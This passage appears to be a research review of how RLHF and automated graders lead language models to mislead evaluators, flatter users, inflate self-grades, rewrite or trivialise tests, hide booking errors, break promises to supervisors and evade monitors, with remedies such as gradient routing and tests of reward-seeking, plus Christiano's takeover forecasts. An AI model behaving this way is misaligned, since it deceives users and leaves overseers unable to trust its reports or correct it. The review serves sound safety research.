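Each group evaluated a model's answers to 250 questions from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had written them. The training reward came from a model of human judgement or, for programming, from the two easiest tests for each problem. Easy tests were used because a pilot study showed that people mostly wrote simple ones. Correctness barely improved in any setting, but approval rose. The table's last two columns cover only questions that both versions got wrong.

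| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, model of general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the reading model was trained, evaluators approved more than half of its wrong answers, which is worse than guessing. They used the full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so neither group was putting in less effort. The trained reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, yet its faulty programs could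 pass every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind these experiments and found that the training program had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. According to an assessment by the language model GPT-4o, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from the shortened stories. The reward models received no story, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right.

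Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model, this time supplying the full stories, using a newer language model and having it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, but it may not fully explain why the original model's accuracy fell slightly. They did not repeat the human evaluations.

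*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team, who say that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts and that withholding the story simulates the situation of a person who has no time to check it. The second point is somewhat persuasive, because a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at ordinary speed and the evaluators had three.

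The criticism does not change the finding that people approved more wrong answers after training. But it undermines the claim that standard training produces such answers, at least for the reading task. In the programming task, the program cut off about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### Agreement and confidence

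Wen and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or sycophantic (agreeing with or flattering the user). If supervisors prefer such answers, a reward model will learn to score them higher. The strength of this preference depends on which people researchers ask.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared preferred and rejected answers in three collections of human choices. A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user. The gap between preferred and rejected answers is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

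| Collection | Who chose | Overall gap | Gap for invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining themselves as the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, so the results are only weak evidence that people generally prefer flattery. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on many valid claims may still learn to associate agreement with reward, and then agree with invalid claims.

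People who talk to a chatbot themselves show a clearer preference for sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9 per cent higher in quality than other replies and trusted the system more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants if anything liked an ordinary chatbot better than a more sycophantic version.

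An experiment by Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, may explain the difference. They gave one language model four sets of instructions and measured its accuracy when a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer. The model was 81.9 per cent accurate when told to put accuracy first, 59.6 per cent with no special instructions and 8.7 per cent when told to agree almost no matter what. About 400 people then discussed policy or revised emails with one of the four versions. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the ordinary and sycophantic versions about the same.

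The ordinary model already agreed with people a great deal, so more agreement did not raise its ratings, but less agreement lowered them. If this pattern is general, training on users' approval would make a model less likely to correct people, but would not necessarily make it flatter them more and more.

### Judging with an AI's help

A supervisor who cannot check a model's work could ask an AI for help, but the help improves the reward only if it lets people find mistakes they would otherwise miss. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a language model, which they knew was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from about 55 to 71 per cent, but the model alone scored 75 per cent. Reading arguments for both possible answers beforehand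 helped people when the model was wrong, but did not improve their accuracy overall. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had better results with a narrower task. People and an AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI only 60.5 per cent. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

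When people saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning and evidence, they did better if the verdict was right and worse if it was wrong. Search results and quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent. Once people had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were working alone.

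Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, extended this work to 3,957 items, including lies told by language models and unsafe plans by AI agents. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Groups of three people without help were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3 per cent of the time. Because the groups and the model made different mistakes, someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0 per cent of the time.

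People who had help from an AI made mistakes more like the AI's. One method showed people three answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but on questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. Results were similar with a second method, in which Google's Gemini divided up the task and usually filled in most of the answers. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with the first method and 84.9 per cent with the second. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish that the help caused the change. If it did, that would be a serious problem for training, because a reward can correct a model's mistakes only where the supervisor disagrees with them.

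### Exploited errors and deliberate influence

Training can reinforce answers that exploit an evaluator's error even if the model isn't trying to influence the evaluator. If people overrate confident answers, those answers earn more reward and become more common. To exploit the error deliberately, the model would have to choose an answer because of its expected effect on the evaluator. Both processes could produce the same text and receive the same approval.

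Wen's design compares approval with correctness before and after training, so it can show whether training exploited evaluators' errors, but not whether the model was trying to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues call the effect unintended, meaning that the developers did not intend it. The user studies of sycophancy instead measure how people respond to a system that experimenters have told to flatter them.

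Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading programs from the model's internal activity. They used a probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a certain cue. On the model Wen and colleagues trained, the probe did little better than chance. That model may not have represented its faulty programs as deceptive, or it may have done so in a way the probe could not detect.

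A better test would change what the model believes about its evaluator. The reading model might invent quotations when it expects a hurried reader, but stop when it learns that the reader knows the whole story. That would suggest it invented them to influence the reader, because a fixed habit should persist.

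## Experiments that train language models where the feedback can be influenced

Wen and colleagues rewarded language models for work that a stand-in for human judgement would approve, and people then approved more of the models' wrong answers. Other researchers have trained language models with more opportunity to influence the feedback, such as a user the model can persuade or a grading program it can edit. Some of these experiments give the model a way to influence the feedback, so they show only how training affects its use of that method. Others leave the model to find a way itself, which also tests whether it can do so through ordinary trial and error.

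*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) trained a model on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to its own reward code. The model sometimes tampered with the code. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes these cases as very rare and the series of tasks as carefully crafted. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) adds that the files the model edited played no part in its actual training, so the model was never rewarded for tampering. The experiment tested whether a habit of gaming carries over to tampering. Later experiments tested what happens when a model does gain reward by influencing it.

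### A model that marks its own work

A model has the most influence over its feedback when it sets its own reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* describes an experiment in which two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, completed a task and then graded their own answers between 0 and 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward was an external measure of accuracy. The grading prompt was the same in both, so any difference between them comes from control over the reward. A control group received the external reward and gave no grades.

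When its grades affected the reward, Llama soon graded its own one-sentence news summaries at about 0.95, while their accuracy against reference summaries was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control group. The gap between grade and accuracy reached about 0.92 for summaries, compared with 0.20 for judging whether film reviews were positive. But the models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when the grades did not affect the reward, so control over the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92 gap.

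The researchers suggest that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks because honest work there looks less promising. A simpler reason may be that inflation cannot exceed 1 minus the accuracy, and accuracy on the summaries was so low that it left the most room for inflation. A model can also overrate itself and still do the task. Mistral overrated itself on single-digit arithmetic but still had an accuracy of 0.75.

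The same paper proves that if a model can always give itself a reward of 1, and honest work gets at most r, then inflating the grade is better by at least 1 − r at every step. The result holds for any discount factor, including 0, so even a learner that ignores future rewards has this incentive. The model does not have to understand that its grade determines its reward, because training reinforces any high grade that it gives by chance.

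### Users who can be talked round

Companies that run chatbots collect a more realistic kind of feedback, the thumbs up or thumbs down that a user gives after a conversation. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on ratings from users simulated by language models, mostly copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round the model held conversations, and training then made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely. The conversations had about 128,000 different starting points across four kinds of use.

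In one of the four settings, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned the error. The trained model told them the booking had succeeded, carried on as if it had not tried to book anything, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. Lang and colleagues had predicted this from theory, with their example of an agent that hides error messages. In the other settings, the model encouraged users who wanted approval for drug use, violence or theft, played down the risks of harmful choices they were considering, and agreed with extreme political opinions. Before training, the model had almost always behaved well, except in some of its advice on harmful choices. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

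In these runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible for something like therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, most of whom gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were "gameable", the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat everyone else properly.

An invented example shows why so small a minority is enough. Suppose sensible users rate good advice +1 and harmful encouragement −1, and gameable users do the reverse. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, a model that always gives good advice averages 0.96, and one that always encourages harm averages −0.96. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives each the response it rates highly averages 1. The gain of 0.04 is small, but the model loses no reward from the other 98 per cent of users. To tell the groups apart,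 the model needs some cue. In the experiment, each user came with a short background that implied either gullibility and dependence on the chatbot or independence. The targeting persisted when Williams and colleagues removed the references to gullibility, so the model could also use other differences between the groups.

Paid annotators are harder to target. A model usually has no information about the person who will score its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. This protection disappears if the annotators chat with the model themselves, because the conversation reveals something about them.

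Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the training data. It did improve the model's results on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. The tests were also poor at detecting harmful behaviour. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as the original model, and the one that targeted 2 per cent of therapy users was indistinguishable from the original on these tests.

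The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, and the filter often missed this.

When the experimenters gave a trained model a private space for reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes after misreading the user. The training had never included written reasoning, yet the model's explanations had shifted along with its behaviour, so reading them would not reliably reveal why it behaved that way.

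The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. The experimenters set up the simulated users to give harmful replies good ratings, so the results show what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are. The experiments also covered only one or two turns of conversation. Training over up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer horizons make manipulation worse. The results did extend to other models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2.

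### Answers that shape the reward model

A model can also change its future reward without misleading anyone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the answers that people compare usually come from the model in training. Hahm and colleagues show how an irrelevant habit in those answers can pass into the reward model. They first trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B whose better answers tended to mention "AI" and whose worse answers did not, whenever the prompt contained the words "can you". Ordinary training then went as follows:

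1. The model wrote four answers to each prompt.
2. A judge ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a comparison pair.
3. In 41.2 per cent of pairs only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.1 per cent only the rejected one did.
4. The reward model learned from these pairs, which record the winner but not the reason. Given two answers with similar content, it scored the one that mentioned "AI" at 5.84 on average and the other at 5.23.
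5. Reinforcement learning favoured high-scoring answers, and the share that mentioned "AI" rose from 19 to about 100 per cent.

Under the usual formula for reward models, a lead of 0.61 implies a 65 per cent chance that the judge prefers the answer with the keyword. But when two answers differed mainly in the keyword, the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without it 79 per cent of the time. Human judges behaved like GPT-4.1 in the original comparisons. The keyword appeared only in the preferred answer in 36.1 per cent of their pairs, and only in the rejected answer in 1.3 per cent.

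The reward model's error is only part of the cause. Hahm and colleagues also tested four independent reward models that preferred answers without the keyword when the content was similar. They used best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The keyword still became more common, because the answers that contained it really were better.

Most of this effect follows from simple arithmetic. If a share p of answers have the habit and always score higher than the rest, the best of N answers has it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table compares this with a version of the experiment that had no trigger phrase and used a reward model trained on the model's own answers.

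| Answers to choose from | Predicted share with the keyword | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 70.2% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 91.1% | 81.6% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 97.2% |

Selection makes a habit more common only if the habit is linked to quality. Choosing among 16 answers raised the share containing the keyword from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent when answers with the keyword were only slightly better, but did not raise it when they were no better.

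The biased comparisons can also affect a model that never had the habit. When Hahm and colleagues used them to train reward models for two such models, the keyword's share rose from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. Taking the comparison answers from a different model would therefore not solve the problem if that model had the same habit.

The keyword is harmless, but the same procedure amplified all nine of the other biases that Hahm and colleagues tried, including sexism, the promotion of brands such as Nike, and statements favouring the model's own preservation. Specialised reward models slowed the increase in bias, but they also removed much of the improvement in quality. Collecting new comparisons over five rounds had the same drawback.

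Hahm and colleagues distinguish this from reward tampering because it reinforces an unwanted behaviour instead of serving to maximise reward. The model does not have to know that it is in training. Everitt and colleagues' definition might still cover the case, since designers rely on the comparisons to reflect quality and the model's own outputs stop them from doing so. The experimenters created the link between bias and quality themselves, and whether ordinary training produces such links is still an open question.

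### Programs that check code

Simulated users and ranked answers stand in for human judgement. In programming tasks, the reward often comes from a program that tests the model's code. A trick that fools this program works every time until somebody fixes the program, whereas a person may become suspicious. Results from automated graders are therefore weak evidence of how easily a model would learn to manipulate people.

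In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models permission to rewrite the function that tested their solutions, but never mentioned this in the prompts. A program that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned another 3. In about the first ten training steps, many attempts replaced the tests, but usually with real checks that the model's own program failed. For the next 15 steps or so, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to replacing the tests, this time with code that checked nothing, and this soon became their main strategy. Both models followed this pattern in all five runs.

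Wu and Tang call the early attempts failed hacking. A more innocent explanation is that language models were trained on a lot of code with tests attached and tend to write both. If so, the models came across the exploit through a harmless habit, and training then reinforced the version that earned reward.

The models' return to cheating depended on how much reward they could earn honestly. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini solved enough that it never resumed cheating, but the weaker Llama-3.2-3B did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models resumed cheating. This agrees with the formal account of incentives, in which the same opportunity to cheat becomes less attractive as honest work earns more reward.

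In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on many coding tasks with exploitable flaws, without telling them that the flaws existed. Both learned to cheat. The researchers had designed one group of tasks to prevent any single trick from working on all of them, but both models found one that did, by interfering with software that every test relied on. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning beforehand, but the researchers never saw Kimi state that it was going to cheat.

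Cheating also became more common, though unevenly, on tasks the models had not trained on. The models typically tried the first trick they came up with and stopped if it failed, even when a short search would have found another. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a collection of tricks from training and a mild tendency to use them, rather than a general drive for reward.

### What else changes when a model learns to cheat

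A model that learns to cheat a grader may start to misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports a strong case in coding environments from the company's real training. The model learned about possible exploits either from its prompt or from earlier training on synthetic documents, such as invented articles. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary of the results, after the model learned to cheat, it showed consistent misalignment across the evaluations, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

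Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). The models learned to cheat in most conditions, even when the prompt described the exploits and included an instruction not to use them. The wider effects were much less consistent. The table gives results for Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, from the runs with listed scores. The overall score is an average over six tests, one of which checks whether the model will frame a colleague.

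| Model | Source of knowledge about exploits | Overall misalignment | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0–4.3% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 10.0–12.8% | 39–65% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 5.7–6.3% | 15–25% |
| Olmo 7B | Both | 10.1–14.8% | 44–71% |
| Olmo 32B | Both | 5.6% | 16% |

A single test dominates these averages. In the run that scored 12.8 per cent, framing a colleague contributed 10.8 points. Some of the misalignment also came from sources other than cheating. Reading the documents raised the scores of two models before they had any chance to cheat, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. Olmo 7B also drifted slightly towards misalignment when Golechha and colleagues trained it on the same tasks with the exploits disabled. Combining the documents with the prompt lowered GPT-OSS 120b's score.

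Yudelson and Ivanov gave their models neither documents about cheating nor hints, and found almost no wider misalignment. The models scored about zero on the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted monitoring, as it had before training. Both models did become misaligned after ordinary supervised training on bad examples, so they were capable of it. One possible explanation is that documents about cheating teach a model to see cheating as a single trait of a malicious character, while a model that discovers its tricks separately forms no such association. The comparison cannot establish this, because the training runs also differed in their tasks, models and settings.

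If the association is the problem, changing how the model interprets cheating might help. In inoculation prompting, developers state in the training prompt that the cheat is acceptable, then remove the statement before the model is used. The model still learns to cheat, but doing so no longer violates its instructions. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, this worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues, as did preventing the cheating and adding varied safety training from human feedback.

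Yudelson and Ivanov tested the opposite instruction. They kept rewarding cheating but told their trained models, in very strong terms, never to cheat. The models briefly cheated less, then resumed. Their scores on the wider tests hardly changed, although the reasoning above suggests they should have worsened. Defying an instruction was therefore not enough to make these models misaligned.

The effect of permission to cheat also seems to depend on how the model receives it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a model trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour, and then on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that it could pass by cheating. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. A statement in the prompt applies to the current task, while a general belief about cheating may have less influence on what the model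 learns from that task.

Training with prompts that permit misbehaviour can also help reduce the cheating itself. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them as if the prompt had allowed it. The model learns to behave well even when its instructions do not require it, although the reward is as flawed as before.

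### Penalties and removable parts

When Uesato and colleagues penalised detected tampering in their simulations, the agent learned to tamper in ways the detector missed. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in language models and proposed a way to avoid it in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. The work came from the MATS fellowship programme and had one co-author from Anthropic. Anthropic's alignment blog published a summary in October 2026.

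In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles and returned a program to check its own solution. The model earned full reward if the solution passed the check. It could cheat by making the check trivial, dropping one of the rules, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor recognised only trivial checks. With no intervention, the model came to use trivial checks in most attempts. With a penalty for flagged attempts, it stopped using them entirely but dropped a rule in about 26 per cent of attempts, which developers who relied on the monitor would have missed.

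Ward and colleagues did not change the reward, but used the monitor to decide which parts of the network should learn. They added two sets of artificial neurons to the model, one to keep and one to remove later. Attempts that the monitor flagged updated only the removable set, while all other attempts updated both. They also trained the model on separate coding problems with the removable set switched off, so that it could work without those neurons.

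At the end of training, the complete model still used trivial checks in up to 38 per cent of attempts. After the researchers deleted the removable neurons, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before training. When the researchers ignored the monitor and let every attempt update both sets of neurons, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time after the deletion, so the drop in cheating depended on sorting the attempts as well as deleting neurons.

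Unlike a penalty, the method gives the model no reason to switch to tricks that the monitor cannot detect, because flagged and unflagged tricks earn the same reward. In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, flagging some forms of a trick was enough to suppress the others. One of these tasks rewarded certain emphatic words, and the monitor did not flag one of them. In these tasks, however, the researchers also penalised flagged attempts by the version of the model that they meant to keep.

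In a larger test, Qwen3-32B learned from records of other models' programming work, some of which contained cheating. It never cheated afterwards, even when given prompts meant to elicit cheating, and it solved as many problems as a model trained on perfectly filtered records. The training was supervised and used no reward. Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that their experiments cover only small models and simple monitors.

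The experiments did not test the method on human feedback, where the monitor may be the weak point. The monitor must recognise at least some of the misbehaviour for training to direct the rest to the same neurons. In the booking task, GPT-4o-mini could spot false claims of success but often missed attempts to talk the user out of the trip. If a model could influence people only in such subtle ways, training would direct very little of that behaviour to the removable neurons.

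## Whether trained models aim at the reward itself

A language model that rewrites its own tests may be trying to get a high score, or it may have just learned a habit of rewriting tests. The formal arguments about tampering concern agents that choose actions for the reward they expect. These arguments do not show whether training produces such agents, and researchers have only recently begun to measure this.

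### Reward as a training signal

The best-known objection is Alex Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". In deep reinforcement learning, the algorithm uses each reward to adjust the network, strengthening whatever computation led to the rewarded action. Turner argues that this shapes what the network does but need not make the network want reward. Suppose a software repair agent earns high scores for thousands of sound repairs. Training strengthens whatever produced them, which could be a concern for working software, a set of habits for finding faults, or a desire for high scores. If the agent has never overwritten the file that records its scores, no reward has strengthened a tendency to do so. An agent that cared about working software would have a reason to leave the file alone, because false scores could train that concern out of it.

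Michael Cohen's reply relies on tasks that a fixed policy cannot handle, such as the series of unfamiliar video games. An agent that has to learn its goal as it works must treat something it observes as evidence of that goal, so it has to choose between the distal and proximal hypotheses.

Cohen's reply shows that some capable agents must use reward as information, but an agent can do that without wanting reward above all else. A new employee, for example, can learn what a job requires from a manager's reactions without caring only about the manager's approval. Turner's objection is strongest for a system that has stopped learning, and Cohen's reply is strongest for one that keeps learning while in use, so each could be right about different systems.

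The researcher Steven Byrnes takes a middle position. In Byrnes's account, a planning agent judges a plan by how good the ideas in it seem, and each reward adds value to the ideas that were active when it arrived. Once the agent understands that it has a reward signal, the idea of that signal may gain some value too, giving the agent a weak drive towards it. The agent would be most likely to tamper with the signal when that was easy and safe, but it would not sacrifice everything else for more reward, much as most people know that certain drugs are intensely pleasurable and still don't organise their lives around them.

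Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), use the term "situational awareness" for a model's ability to apply knowledge about its own circumstances, including what its supervisors look for and what they can check. A model that understood its training in this way could choose to exploit flaws in the reward only where it expected people not to notice. If supervisors penalised the exploits they caught, training would favour models that were better at predicting which exploits would go unnoticed. The model would not have to value reward for its own sake, because it might seek high scores to avoid modification and so protect some other aim.

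### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and making the important decisions, while people who try to stop them are as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

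The warning rests partly on how developers train models. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports that the lecturers said training on people's ratings gives a model an incentive to score well instead of teaching it to help, and that models are learning to game the grading. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's remark that models can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

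In an interview a few days later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said the risk of takeover in the coming year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and would be considerably higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

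These figures are one expert's judgement and depend on how fast AI improves and how well companies protect their models. Experiments can test whether training makes models attend more to what a grader rewards, but not the overall forecast.

### Why good behaviour does not settle the question

If the grader rewards sound repairs, a model that aims to satisfy the grader and a model that aims to do what its developers want will both produce sound repairs. They receive the same reward, so the reward does not favour either. They behave differently only where what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want, or where the model believes that it does.

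Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this difference to build a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor in ordinary use. They agree with Turner that a model can consistently earn high reward without any concept of reward, and they do not count such a model as reward-seeking.

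The simplest test would be a prompt in which the user asks for one thing and a grader rewards another. In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. But models often recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, the model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. A reward-seeking model can therefore pass the test by doing what it expects graders to reward.

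### Training on opposite facts

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed before the test began. For each comparison, they did the following:

1. They described two imaginary worlds. In one, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, the two preferences are reversed.
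2. A language model turned each world into about 9,200 invented documents, half about each party, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers.
3. They trained one copy of the model on the first set of documents and another copy on the second.
4. Both copies did the same programming tasks, in prompts that did not mention these preferences, and the researchers counted how often each copy used comprehensions.

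The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the other party prefers them

The gap is positive when the model follows the grader's preference and negative when it follows the other party's. The documents avoid describing AI systems that follow either preference, because the model might just imitate those systems.

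Each world needs two parties with opposite preferences, to rule out the possibility that a model follows one party because it assumes the other would want it to. In early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, and used them because it reasoned that the leadership would want to respect the law. Similarly, a model that aims to help users might assume that they like whatever the grader rewards.

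The researchers compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. They also tested two other matters of style, whether to use single or double quotation marks and how a program handles errors. Before averaging over tasks, they converted each rate p to log(p/(1 − p)), because a rate close to 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent counts about the same as one from 95 to 98 per cent.

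### Results across the o3 training run

OpenAI supplied four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from the reinforcement learning that developed o3's abilities, before any safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 retrained copies, one for every combination of three matters of style, six pairs of parties and two directions.

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anything they read. The rise was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on two of the other three main sets of tasks, and Højmark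 and colleagues do not know why.

They then replaced style with honesty. In one world, the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty; in the other, their preferences are reversed. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
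|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise were about twice as high in the first world as in the second. The late checkpoint's odds were almost 70 times as high. A second test, in which the model faced penalties unless it falsified official reports, showed a similar pattern.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any of the documents, so it did not learn to lie from them. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task in the world those documents described. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set, perhaps because both sets discussed honesty a lot.

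Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations for the rise, including that the late checkpoint had absorbed the documents better, or that it reasoned for longer and so had more chance to recall them. They found none of these adequate. They also expect a model's concept of a grader to become sharper as its abilities grow. If so, the later checkpoints may have more readily connected the grader in the documents with the one that had scored them, which could explain part of the rise.

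### Validation and criticism

To test whether the method could correctly identify a model's priorities, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the trained version had moved towards users.

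For a more independent check, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models it had trained to cheat on programming tests. The table gives the average grader gap for comprehensions over the three opposing parties.

| Base model | Before training to cheat | After training to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood already had the impression that GPT-OSS picked up cheating faster and reasoned about reward more openly, which fits the difference between the two models. The documents mentioned none of the tricks the models had learned, so Højmark and colleagues infer that the models have a broad tendency to satisfy graders. Yudelson and Ivanov, who trained the same two base models to cheat, saw no such general drive. The two findings are compatible if cheating makes a model more attentive to graders without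 making it search hard for ways to satisfy them.

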